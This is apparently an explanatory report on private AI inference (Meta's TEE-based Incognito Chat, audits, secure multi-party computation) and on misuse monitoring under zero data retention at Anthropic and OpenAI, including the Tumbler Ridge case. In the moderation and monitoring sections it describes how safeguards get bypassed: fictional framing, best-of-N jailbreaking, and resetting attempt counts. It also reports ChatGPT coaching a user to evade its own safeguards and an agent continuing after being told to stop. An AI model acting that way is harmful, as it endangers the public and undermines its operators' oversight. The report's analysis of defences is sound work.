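1. Her phone gets an anonymous token from Meta. The token later proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user, without revealing which one.
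2. The phone contacts a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay removes the phone's internet address and passes the request to Meta, which picks a TEE without knowing who is asking.
3. The phone sends the TEE a random number. The TEE creates a new encryption key, and its AMD processor signs a report that covers the random number, the key and fingerprints of the software.
4. The phone checks AMD's signature and the processor's security updates. It also checks that a third company, Cloudflare, has recorded the software's fingerprints in a log. If a check fails, the phone does not send the question.
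5. The phone encrypts the question so that only the TEE can open it.
6. Inside the TEE, a program called the orchestrator decrypts the question and sends it over another encrypted connection to the model, which runs in a TEE of its own.
7. The orchestrator encrypts the answer and returns it. It has no database, and the model's working memory of the question lasts only as long as the request.

The server keeps no record of the conversation, so the phone has to send all of it again with each follow-up question. The chat disappears when the patient leaves it, which protects her privacy but can make the advice less safe. If she asks about a different painkiller next week, she has to mention the warfarin again, whereas a chatbot with a memory might warn her unprompted.

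The relay protects against targeted attacks. An attacker who had rigged one of Meta's servers and wanted a particular journalist's questions would need to steer her requests to that server, which is hard without knowing which requests are hers. The protection is weaker for some features, which send encrypted data straight to Meta once the phone has a TEE. Meta may then see the phone's internet address. For these features, Meta relies on choosing servers at random.

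Web search is a larger exception. When a question requires current information, the model sends a plaintext search query out of the TEE to Meta, which forwards it to a search engine. Meta does not attach the user's identity, and it limits the model to five queries per question and 100 characters per query. Users can see the queries or turn the feature off. But "ibuprofen with warfarin after hip surgery" fits within 100 characters, so Meta could still learn the substance of a question, though not who asked it.

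### What the auditors examined

Meta hired two security firms to look for flaws before it launched the summarising feature. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from 12 weeks of work, eight of them high-severity. The full report (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes six engineer-weeks on the servers as Meta had set them up and four on the WhatsApp feature's code.

Several of the flaws would have let an attacker get around remote attestation. For example, the signed report originally contained nothing specific to the current connection. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have copied its report and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and shown phones the old report. The phones would have accepted it and sent the attacker their messages. Meta fixed this by adding the random number, which is different for every connection.

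Another flaw was that the server loaded a settings file after the processor had taken the software's fingerprint. A malicious employee could have used the file to start a program that copied out every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid.

According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta fixed 16 issues completely and four partly before launch. It deliberately left the other eight, which were minor, unfixed. Christakis and Swire write that Meta fixed all eight high-severity issues before release.

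The second firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days reviewing the summarising feature, mostly by reading its source code (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025, *Security and Privacy Assessment*). Its consultants made 21 findings, and Meta had fixed 16 of them by the end of the review. One finding was that Meta supplied the keys that phones use to encrypt requests sent through the relay, so it could have recognised one person's requests by giving her a unique key. Phones now get these keys from Fastly.

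Users still have to trust that Fastly and Meta won't work together to identify them. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so what mainly deters them from colluding is the damage to their reputation if they were caught. Apple's users have to place similar trust in its relay operators. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, reports that Fastly and Cloudflare run Apple's relays and could collude with Apple to send a chosen user to a compromised server. Researchers have also broken TEEs by attacking the hardware, which a software review cannot rule out.

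NCC Group (2025) separately audited Google's Private AI Compute. The audit took 100 person-days, including 15 for a public summary, and examined selected components in detail, including the relay and the encryption between Google's front-end servers and the model. Google calls outside validation of its design "a foundational step" and plans to let outsiders verify more. Trail of Bits lists another audit of the system, dated September 2026.

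The two audits of Meta's system do not certify that its AI gives good answers. Bakos Lang and colleagues read the summariser's standing instructions and judged its models "fit for purpose". They added that a specialised model might write better summaries, but that this was purely a matter of quality and did not increase the risk to users. That is reasonable for a security audit of a tool that summarises group chats, but a poor answer from a chatbot that answers questions about drugs is itself a risk.

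Both audits also predate Incognito Chat. The summariser that NCC Group reviewed used an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, while Incognito Chat launched with a different model, Muse Spark.

### Moderation inside the TEE

Meta can't read these conversations, but it can build safeguards into the software that processes them. Christakis and Swire describe several. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and to direct people who mention suicide to sources of help. Separate safety classifiers can trigger a refusal even if the model would have answered. If a user keeps trying to get past these safeguards, the chatbot temporarily stops responding.

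Meta confirms that some models in the TEE may classify what users write. It also hides how much data passes between the orchestrator and these classifiers, since someone watching the traffic might otherwise guess the result. In the summarising feature, a second model also checks whether each summary meets Meta's standards.

Suppose the would-be poisoner asks about a lethal dose. The classifier gives the question a risk score of 0.93, and Meta has set the limit at 0.9, so the chatbot refuses. He tries again and says he is writing a crime novel. This time the score is 0.6, so the chatbot answers, and nobody at Meta learns of the refusal or the answer.

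A temporary block might not delay him for long. Since the server keeps nothing between requests, it can probably count his attempts only from the history his phone sends. If so, he could clear the count by opening a new chat, unless the app keeps a record.

Christakis and Swire accept that classifiers miss ambiguous requests, new jailbreaks, role-play that hides a real intention, and requests that build up over many messages. Classifiers on ordinary chatbots miss these too, but there an investigator can come across the crime-novel conversation later and tighten the rules.

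### What the operator gives up

A company that can't see refusals has trouble telling whether its rules work. If an update made the classifier refuse nurses' questions about maximum doses, Meta would probably find out from complaints. It could learn some of this without reading anyone's chats. Its TEEs already export counts of requests and errors, and in principle they could also export a daily count of refusals, with a little random noise added to protect individuals. A sudden jump in that count would show that something had changed, but not which questions were affected.

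Investigation is affected more. If the police suspect a poisoning and ask Meta what the suspect discussed in Incognito Chat, Meta has no conversation to give them. It also can't compare the content of different requests to detect misuse, because it neither keeps the requests nor knows which came from the same person.

Meta also can't warn the police about a threat it never saw. Christakis and Swire expect companies that adopt this design to report fewer threats. They add that it may be harder to hold these companies liable for conversations they could not have known about.

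Meta also learns less from its chatbot's mistakes because it has no logs of the conversations to review. Christakis and Swire expect that users will be able to report a conversation, which would send it to Meta. They guess that Meta will otherwise improve its models with public and licensed data, text generated by other models, and perhaps federated learning.

### A gain in confidentiality and a cost in accountability

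Christakis and Swire consider Incognito Chat a real advance, and a comparison with "temporary" chats on other services supports their view. The provider of a temporary chat still receives it in readable form and may keep it for weeks. If Meta's system works as described, there is no stored conversation for an employee to read, a hacker to steal or a court to demand.

They also acknowledge a drawback. Nobody can review the conversations afterwards, so they argue that accountability has to move to the design stage, when developers decide what the classifiers should catch and what the model should refuse. But Meta keeps its models and their standing instructions private, so outsiders can't examine much of that design either. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggest depositing the private components with a third party as a partial remedy. If someone later raised a concern, an investigator could establish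 exactly what the TEE had been running.

The case for outside scrutiny is stronger for these services than for encrypted messaging. WhatsApp carries what people write to each other, but Meta's model writes one side of every Incognito Chat. As Christakis and Swire put it, the provider "originates content it cannot inspect". That is a good reason to test the model thoroughly, but a weaker reason to read everyone's chats, because testers don't need them.

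Police forces will probably object that they are losing evidence. Christakis and Swire reply that investigators now have more material than ever from other sources, such as location records and cloud backups. This is a fair answer when police already have a suspect, but it doesn't help with a poisoner whom nobody suspects yet and whose questions to the chatbot may be the only warning.

Meta does not offer the same privacy in all its products. On 8 May 2026, five days before it announced Incognito Chat, it removed optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages. Meta said few people had used the option, though some observers suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups.

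### Matthew Green's doubts about private agents

The cryptographer Matthew Green raises a different problem on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, in a post about Apple's June 2026 announcement. He accepts that private inference probably protects users from the company that runs the model, but he worries about an AI agent that can also search the web and send messages.

Green imagines asking an agent to arrange a business dinner for six. The agent reads his messages to find out when everyone is free, and learns that one guest, Mike, is allergic to Sichuan pepper and is having an affair. To find a restaurant, it sends a search engine a list of thirty facts about the guests. The TEE has worked as designed, but the search engine's operator now knows things Mike told a friend in confidence.

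The same agent reads emails from strangers, so a stranger could hijack it through an email. A government could also require the company to make the agent look for crimes. Green writes that no cryptography protects people from an agent instructed to "report anything suspicious to the government because I programmed you that way".

A reader replied to the post, without giving sources, that Apple's agents cannot directly access the internet. If so, Apple has closed one of the routes Green describes, but an agent that can send messages could still reveal Mike's secrets to the other guests.

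Green's argument is compatible with Christakis and Swire's, because they assessed a text-only chatbot that can do little besides answer. Incognito Chat has only a small version of the problem Green describes, in its search queries, and Meta's 100-character limit reduces how much each query can reveal. The problem will grow as Meta adds abilities. Meta has announced Side Chat, which will let Meta AI use the context of a WhatsApp conversation between people, so the model will also handle what the user's friends have written. As an AI system becomes able to do more with the information it has, privacy depends more on its behaviour and less on the TEE.

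### Private inference by cryptography alone

Secure multi-party computation can also hide questions from the company answering them, and it needs no special hardware. Two or more servers work on a question together, and none of them can read it. Suppose the father's phone splits his daughter's weight, 22, into two numbers that add up to it, such as 1,000 and −978. It sends one number to each of two servers run by different companies. Each server multiplies its number by 15, which gives 15,000 and −14,670. The phone adds these and gets 330, the same wrong dose as before, and neither server receives the 22.

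Multiplication is easy because each server can work alone. Comparisons, such as checking whether the child weighs less than 40 kilograms, are harder, and language models need many of them. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes a faster way to do them.

In a simplified version, all numbers run from 0 to 99 and then start again at 0, like hours on a clock. The servers add a secret number, say 90, to the weight. Each holds only part of the 90, so neither can work it out. The sum is 112, which becomes 12. Both servers may see the 12 because any weight could have produced it. The same shift moves the weights below 40 to 90 to 99 and 0 to 29. Since 12 is in that range, the child weighs less than 40 kilograms. Keys prepared in advance let each server compute half of this answer without revealing the range, and the servers use their halves to continue the calculation.

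This still takes a lot of time and data. On a text of 128 tokens (words or parts of words), FuseFSS ran GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in 1.07 seconds, about 25% less time than the best earlier system of its kind. The run also used 11.9 gigabytes of single-use keys. A larger model, GPT-Neo, took 5.1 seconds and 65.7 gigabytes. Ma and colleagues estimate that another small model, BERT-base, would take about ten seconds if the servers were connected over a long-distance network, compared with 1.15 seconds in the laboratory. A chatbot must run its model again for each token of a reply, so a long answer would take far more time and keys. Google, by contrast, says that its TEE design can serve its most advanced models to millions of queries per second.

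The two approaches also fail in different ways. With two servers, nobody has to trust a chip maker to keep the question secret, but the companies that run the servers could recover it by combining their halves. In Meta's system, if Meta and Fastly colluded, they would learn who was asking, but the TEE would still hide the question.

### Access control, rate limits and checks on outputs

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient private inference "may complicate monitoring and abuse prevention". They suggest three measures that do not involve reading prompts, and each would catch a different kind of misuse.

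Access control requires users to prove they are entitled to use the service. A laboratory could limit a powerful biology model to its own staff, and a company could exclude someone convicted of misusing its service. This keeps out people the operator already has reason to distrust, but it would not keep out the poisoner, who has an ordinary account and no record.

Rate limits cap the number of requests. Meta already limits how many times each of its anonymous tokens can be used. Such limits would slow down a script that sends 10,000 questions to find a gap in the safeguards, at least until its owner spread the questions over many accounts. They would not stop the poisoner, who needs only three questions.

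Checking outputs could catch the most misuse, because a recipe for a nerve agent is recognisable whatever question produced it. Ma and colleagues propose checking outputs at authorised points where the system deliberately reveals the result. This suits a hospital whose own computer receives each answer before passing it to a doctor. In a private consumer chat, however, someone other than the user would have to see the answers, and a reply that warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin reveals almost as much as the patient's question. The check would also struggle to catch a poisoner, since a drug's correct lethal dose reads the same whether he or a nurse asked for it.

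A program inside a TEE could check the answers without revealing them to anyone, as Meta's second model does with summaries. It could block the recipe, but the operator would not find out that someone had asked for it.

### Published code, inspectable models and observable use

Companies often call these services transparent. This can mean that the code is published, so outsiders can look for ways data could leak; that the model is open to inspection, so they can study what produces the answers; or that someone other than the user can see what people ask and what the system replies.

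| Service | Published code | Inspectable model | Observable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | In part; the host software on Google Cloud is open source | No | Not by Apple |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Limited; auditors have reviewed selected components | No | Not by Google |
| Meta's Private Processing | Eligible researchers can inspect the programs, but much of the source code is private | No | Not by Meta, apart from search queries; users can export a record of their own requests |

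Meta could open the model without giving up any user's privacy, as it did with WhatsApp's scam detector. FuseFSS assumes by default that everyone knows the model's weights, while the questions stay secret. A company may prefer to keep its most valuable models from competitors to protect its business, but doing so does not protect its users' conversations.

Researchers can test even a closed model's replies with invented questions, and they could use Meta's log of model fingerprints to see when to repeat the tests. But real patients may not ask their questions as clearly as researchers do.

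## Misuse monitoring when the provider keeps no data

Meta uses hardware to hide Incognito chats from its staff, while many businesses rely on an AI company's promise of zero data retention (ZDR). Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes ZDR as the arrangement most regulated buyers wanted.

The company can still screen each request as it arrives and refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. But it can't compare today's request with last week's. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that screening requests one at a time was not enough for their most capable models.

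### Why some misuse shows only across requests

Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and a particular user keeps sending requests of a kind that attackers are 1.2 times as likely to send as ordinary users are. Each request multiplies the odds that this user is an attacker by 1.2. The odds start at 1 to 99,999. After one request, the chance is still only about 1 in 83,000, and no sensible company would act on that. After 50 independent requests, the multiplier is

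1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 9,100

The odds that the user is an attacker are now 9,100 to 99,999, or a probability of about 8%. That justifies a closer look but not a ban, since 11 of every 12 users who reach this point are innocent. After 64 requests, the user is more likely than not to be an attacker. A system that keeps no record of earlier requests starts again from 1 in 100,000 with each new one.

Real requests are seldom independent. A toxicologist preparing a lecture might ask 50 questions about poisons in an afternoon, and once the first few have raised suspicion, the rest add little evidence. An attacker can also spread 50 requests over ten accounts, so that each account sends only five, and 1.2⁵ is about 2.5. The chance that any one account belongs to an attacker is then about 1 in 40,000, unless the company links the ten accounts.

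Other attacks succeed through repetition. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If the safeguards stop each version 99% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Anyone who saw the 300 versions together would recognise the attack at once, but a filter that checks each request separately can't detect the pattern, even though nearly all its decisions are correct.

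A chatbot app usually resends the whole conversation with each new message, so a provider that stores no data can still check the conversation so far for misuse. It misses patterns that run across separate conversations or accounts.

The provider also wouldn't have to store any text to add up the odds of misuse, since it could keep one running score per account. But a score includes only what the screening software detected at the time. If investigators learn next week that attackers have been probing a certain hospital database, they can't check who asked about it earlier. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains something over time. The companies disagreed about what to retain and who should hold it.

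### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its "Mythos-class" models for 30 days. The class includes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model, though Fable has extra safeguards, especially for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to accept the rule or do without these models. Nothing changed for consumers because Anthropic already kept their chats.

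Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as one reason for the rule. It also mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, which the company's classifiers can detect only by looking across many requests.

According to the same page, Anthropic's employees could read a conversation only if its systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations using software that blocked copying and downloading and recorded every access in a log they couldn't alter. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it.

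The wording later became looser in places. By October, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* referred to content flagged for "potential harm", omitting the word "serious", and exempted flagged data from the 30-day deletion without mentioning an investigation. It also no longer mentioned the software that prevented copying. Customers have only the wording to rely on, though Anthropic may not have changed what its reviewers do.

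### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI observed, without naming Anthropic, that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. It then previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

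Like Anthropic, OpenAI accepts that it needs some context over time to detect risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports OpenAI's example of several requests that each look like ordinary research but together look like preparation for a cyberattack.

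The customer keeps its prompts and answers in storage that it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems analyse them there or in encrypted storage at OpenAI. If the systems find a risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can look up the requests in its own records and choose to share them in an appeal.

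OpenAI also wants the system to catch faults in the AI itself, such as an agent that continues after its user tells it to stop, so cross-request detection can support oversight of a model as well as misuse monitoring. The system covers eligible business customers but not consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had ZDR.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Less than two weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. Many of these customers understood why Anthropic wanted to keep data but found it hard to use models on those terms. Some must follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports, so letting Anthropic's reviewers see their data was a problem, however carefully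 Anthropic chose them.

Suppose a thief steals a hospital's access key for Claude and uses it to plan break-ins at other companies. The thief asks for a list of common server faults in one session, a script to test login pages in another, and help sorting a list of passwords in a third. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, this is what happens:

1. Claude answers the requests, and copies of the prompts and answers go into the hospital's own cloud storage, encrypted with the hospital's keys.
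2. Anthropic's monitoring software reads a rolling window of this traffic and looks for signs of serious misuse or stolen keys.
3. The software connects the three sessions and creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains neither prompts nor answers.
4. The hospital's security team opens the case, looks up the sessions in its own storage and cancels the stolen key.

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports the start of a public beta on 24 November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, adds that Amazon and Google run the safeguards themselves when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version. The conversations stay in that provider's cloud, so the customer has to trust Amazon or Google, instead of Anthropic, to run the monitoring properly.

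Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary ZDR. For these customers, Anthropic suspended a safeguard it had introduced less than three months earlier as necessary. It may have judged that well-known companies were unlikely to attack anyone, or feared losing them to OpenAI. Even if the companies themselves are trustworthy, some risk remains, because Anthropic itself warns that thieves steal such companies' keys and that this is hard to detect without monitoring.

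### The two systems compared

OpenAI's documentation now lists two versions of its system. In one, the customer stores the data. In the other, called Private Retention, OpenAI does.

| | OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI: Private Retention | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's servers | The customer's cloud account |
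| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, under the plan OpenAI announced in August | The customer |
| What automated review reads | Related prompts and answers | Flagged content and a sample of requests | A rolling window of prompts and answers |
| What the AI company's staff receive | The category and severity of an alert | The category and severity of an alert | The announcement mentions alerts to the customer only |
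| Who investigates | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| When the company's staff may read content | Images flagged as possible child abuse, or if the customer shares it | The same, and when the law requires it | Not in normal operation |

The exception for images is the clearest limit on OpenAI's promise. Even under ZDR, OpenAI's software scans uploaded images for child abuse material, and a person reviews those it flags. OpenAI says American law requires it and other AI companies to report apparent abuse. The software could wrongly flag a hospital's photograph of a toddler's rash, and a stranger at OpenAI might then look at it.

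The remaining differences between Anthropic and OpenAI are small. In August, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the provider to keep the alert. A week later, Anthropic had moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

OpenAI can also move towards Anthropic's original approach. Its Safety Retention policy lets it withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from a customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. After written notice, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. A customer that chose OpenAI to avoid human review could therefore still have its content read by people.

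### What "zero retention" means

The older form of ZDR protected a conversation by leaving no copy for anyone to steal or demand. The new systems need stored data to monitor, and The Stack points out that Anthropic still requires customers to keep it. "Zero" therefore refers only to what the AI company keeps. If the customer is a hospital, a hacker or a lawyer with a subpoena can look for the conversations there. So can the hospital's own managers, which may matter to a nurse who asked Claude about her employment rights.

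Even under zero data retention (ZDR), providers may keep some data. Under OpenAI's ZDR, encrypted data derived from prompts can stay on the machines that run the model for up to 24 hours, so that the model can handle repeated text faster. Some features aren't eligible for ZDR and may store content even when a customer has turned ZDR on. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under its ZDR agreements, and may keep other data to meet legal duties or combat misuse.

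A buyer also has to ask which version a product uses. Anthropic's *API and data retention* distinguishes "Legacy ZDR" from "EFS ZDR", and a record of a conversation exists after Claude has answered under one but not the other. In its September announcement, Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options, each of which a customer had to turn on. A hospital could truthfully tell patients that it used Enterprise Frontier Safeguards even if it had not enabled all three.

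Automated monitoring software has to read everything, so customers also need to know that only the alerts leave it. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues that encryption, secure hardware and remote attestation can guarantee this more strongly than a policy can. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. An update might add a new category of alert. A category and a severity level can't carry the text of a prompt, but an alert called "merger negotiations" would still reveal a lot about a bank. The privacy of the system therefore depends on who decides what it looks for, as it does with a hash list on a phone.

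### Customers as investigators

Both companies leave it to the customer to investigate alerts. This works best when the customer is the victim. The hospital wants to stop a thief using its key, and it knows its own business better than a reviewer at Anthropic would. Its staff can quickly find out whether the odd requests came from a colleague in the IT department.

This arrangement works less well for a small clinic with no security staff. According to Help Net Security, the customer must now provide the staff to review alerts. An alert that arrives on a Friday evening may go unread until Monday. By then, an agent sending several requests a second could have sent hundreds of thousands.

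The arrangement fails if the customer is the attacker. A company that uses Claude to build spyware would receive an alert about its own spyware, and could learn from it which requests to disguise next time. OpenAI's version handles this case better because OpenAI also learns the category and severity and can suspend the account. But OpenAI has to decide without seeing the requests, and would have little to give the police beyond the category and severity. A security firm testing a client's network might trigger the same alert as a criminal. Anthropic could reduce the risk of admitting attackers by vetting customers before they join, but this wouldn't stop a thief using a stolen key.

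Separate storage may also hide campaigns that involve several customers. If a thief has keys from ten companies and sends five requests with each, every company holds a tenth of the evidence. OpenAI could notice ten similar alerts in one week, but it couldn't tell from their category and severity alone that all ten concerned the same target. Under the 30-day rule, an approved reviewer could have compared the requests.

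### Summaries of many conversations

Companies also monitor use in bulk, without looking for a particular attacker. In December 2024, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described a tool for this in *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use*. It works on stored conversations:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
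3. Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
4. The model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that could still identify someone.

An analyst sees that many people asked for help with, say, spreadsheet formulas, but not who they were or what they wrote. If the minimum group size were 100 accounts, a group of four patients asking about the same small clinic would never appear.

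The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. That shows Clio can describe what people mostly talk about, but the test didn't measure how many attackers it would find.

In one case, Clio revealed a network of automated accounts that were using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a filter on individual requests would not have blocked them. Clio can also be used to correct a filter that blocks too much, by showing that a large group of flagged conversations concerns something harmless.

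The minimum group size that protects the four patients makes Clio a poor tool for catching the would-be poisoner, who is one person asking three questions. Clio also needs stored conversations, and Anthropic excluded trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements from its analysis.

Clio's privacy depends largely on a language model identifying private information, and models make mistakes. *Urania* (2025), by researchers at Google, instead applies differential privacy to the grouping and the choice of keywords, which makes small groups even harder to see. Anthropic has also adapted summaries to agents that operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that reviewers can spot harm that builds up over many steps.

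### How well detectors work

Nobody outside the companies can easily measure how well their detectors work, because there is no public dataset of real attacks that labels which users were malicious. Lee (2026) explains in *Inference-Layer Security* that companies don't publish one because it would reveal how many attacks got through, expose them to lawsuits, and show attackers what the detectors look for.

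Lee therefore simulated an AI company and its attackers. In one type of attack, distillation, a competitor collects a model's answers to train its own model on them. The simulated distillation campaigns used about 12 accounts on average. The accounts behaved like ordinary users at first, and skilled attackers shifted work to other accounts when the company suspended one. A detector judged each user's session as a whole, because Lee considers a single request almost useless as evidence.

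Lee scored the detector by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious sessions that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.02 because about 2% of the sessions were malicious.

The detector scored 0.993 against the true labels, which only a simulation can supply, but 0.313 against the labels a real safety team would have. Both scores can be right. Suppose there are 100 attackers and the detector flags exactly those 100, but the safety team has identified only ten of them. The team would count the other 90 flags as false alarms.

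A real company has only the second kind of score. If that score is low, the company can't tell whether the detector is bad or its records are incomplete, and it might discard a good detector. The 0.993 also doesn't show how well a detector would work in reality. Lee invented the simulated attackers' behaviour, and acknowledges that the simplifications made the task easier. For example, simulated accounts never switched from one type of attack to another.

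The detector was much worse at naming the type of attack. It scored 0.295 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall and counts rare types as heavily as common ones, or 0.489 after Lee adjusted how it made decisions. In OpenAI's system, the company sees an alert's category but not the conversation, so if real detectors have similar trouble, OpenAI could often know that something was wrong but be mistaken about what it was.

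Lee's simulation also suggests how much a detector could do without stored text. Timing was among the most useful clues to distillation. Simulated attackers sent a request about every three seconds, with little variation, while a busy ordinary user sent one about every 12 seconds, with much more variation. A company could record these timings as requests arrive and discard the text. But it could not detect the poisoner from timings or other metadata.

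Even 30 days may be too short for some investigations. Lee assumed that a safety team eventually identifies only 10% of distillation sessions, typically after about 90 days. On those assumptions, fewer than 2% of the identifications would come within 30 days, before an ordinary log is deleted. Lee chose the assumed figures by judgement, so the result only illustrates the problem.

### What company threat reports can show

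The best public evidence that monitoring catches misuse comes from AI companies' reports of attacks they have found. Pogorelec cites a case from Anthropic's September 2026 report in which an AI agent attacked roughly 50 organisations, delegated tasks to other agents, and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. A filter that checked each session separately would have missed the connection between them.

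Lee collects several earlier cases. Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so the number of accounts was a better clue than any one account's activity. A Chinese state-sponsored group had Claude carry out 80 to 90% of a spying campaign, with people stepping in only four to six times. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American companies, and most of their requests were presumably ordinary programming questions.

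These reports are good evidence that misuse spread across several requests happens and that companies sometimes detect it. They are weaker evidence for any particular retention rule, because a company can choose which cases to publish and Anthropic had a commercial interest in exposing competitors who copied its model. They also don't show how much misuse goes undetected, since a company that reports ten campaigns may have faced ten or a thousand.

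The method biologists use to count fish in a lake could help estimate the total number of misuse campaigns, including undetected ones. Suppose a company's monitoring finds 40 campaigns in a year. Outside investigators, working from victims' computers, find 50, and ten campaigns are on both lists. The monitoring therefore found 20% of the investigators' campaigns. If it found the same share of all campaigns, there were about 200. The estimate would be too low if careless attackers were easier for both to find, and companies and investigators would have to compare their lists to make it.

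A customer could test detection more directly by having trusted testers run 100 mock attack campaigns through its own account, some in one session and some over several weeks and many accounts, and counting how many trigger an alert. If the system caught 70, its true detection rate for campaigns like these would probably be between about 60% and 80%. The customer could also count how many of the alerts its staff opened, understood and acted on in time. Neither OpenAI's announcement of Private Safety Processing nor Anthropic's announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards includes either figure.

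## Cases in which access to conversations mattered

Supporters of monitoring argue that access to conversations prevents harm, while supporters of private AI argue that removing access protects people. Nobody has tested either claim in a trial, so much of the evidence comes from individual cases.

To stop an attack by reading chats, a company has to notice the right conversation, judge correctly that the danger is real, and get someone to act in time. Access makes detection possible, but it doesn't guarantee good judgement or effective action.

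### Tumbler Ridge

In Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, an 18-year-old named Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in a shooting on 10 February 2026. The victims were her mother and brother, and five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. Later that month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

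O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, described how the company handled the case in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the user's account, and people then reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to inform the police. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, the chats described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning".

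Some employees disagreed. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees debated whether to act. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September. The province alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that for this claim the province cites whistleblowers who spoke to the *Journal*, so the lawsuit adds less to the newspaper's report than it seems to. No court has tested the allegation.

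Detection worked in June 2025, so the dispute over that month is about judgement. Detection failed later, when Van Rootselaar opened a second account. O'Leary writes that OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public, although the company had a system for spotting banned users who return. The ban was the only action OpenAI took, and it didn't keep her off ChatGPT.

British Columbia argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but nobody knows what the police would have found eight months before the attack or what they could lawfully have done about it.

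ChatGPT's own answers are a separate problem. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two articles in the magazine *Mother Jones*. They report that the chatbot called an ammunition device the shooter had 3D-printed "super cute", later advised her on improving it, and told her how to get past its safeguards by calling her scenarios fictional. If so, the model itself was unsafe, and testers posing as a teenager obsessed with shootings could have found this.

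The public may soon be able to check, because on 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered most of the chat logs to be released on 8 December. She held back conversations about making explosives and other weapons. OpenAI had opposed the release, citing British Columbia's privacy law and an American law on stored communications. Corley found the reference to British Columbia's law vague and ruled that OpenAI had not shown that the American law applied to ChatGPT. Nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest, and the province wanted the logs opened. As in Facebook's dispute with the New York University researchers, the ruling shows that the company's privacy argument was weak, but it does not establish the company's motive.

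### What OpenAI changed afterwards

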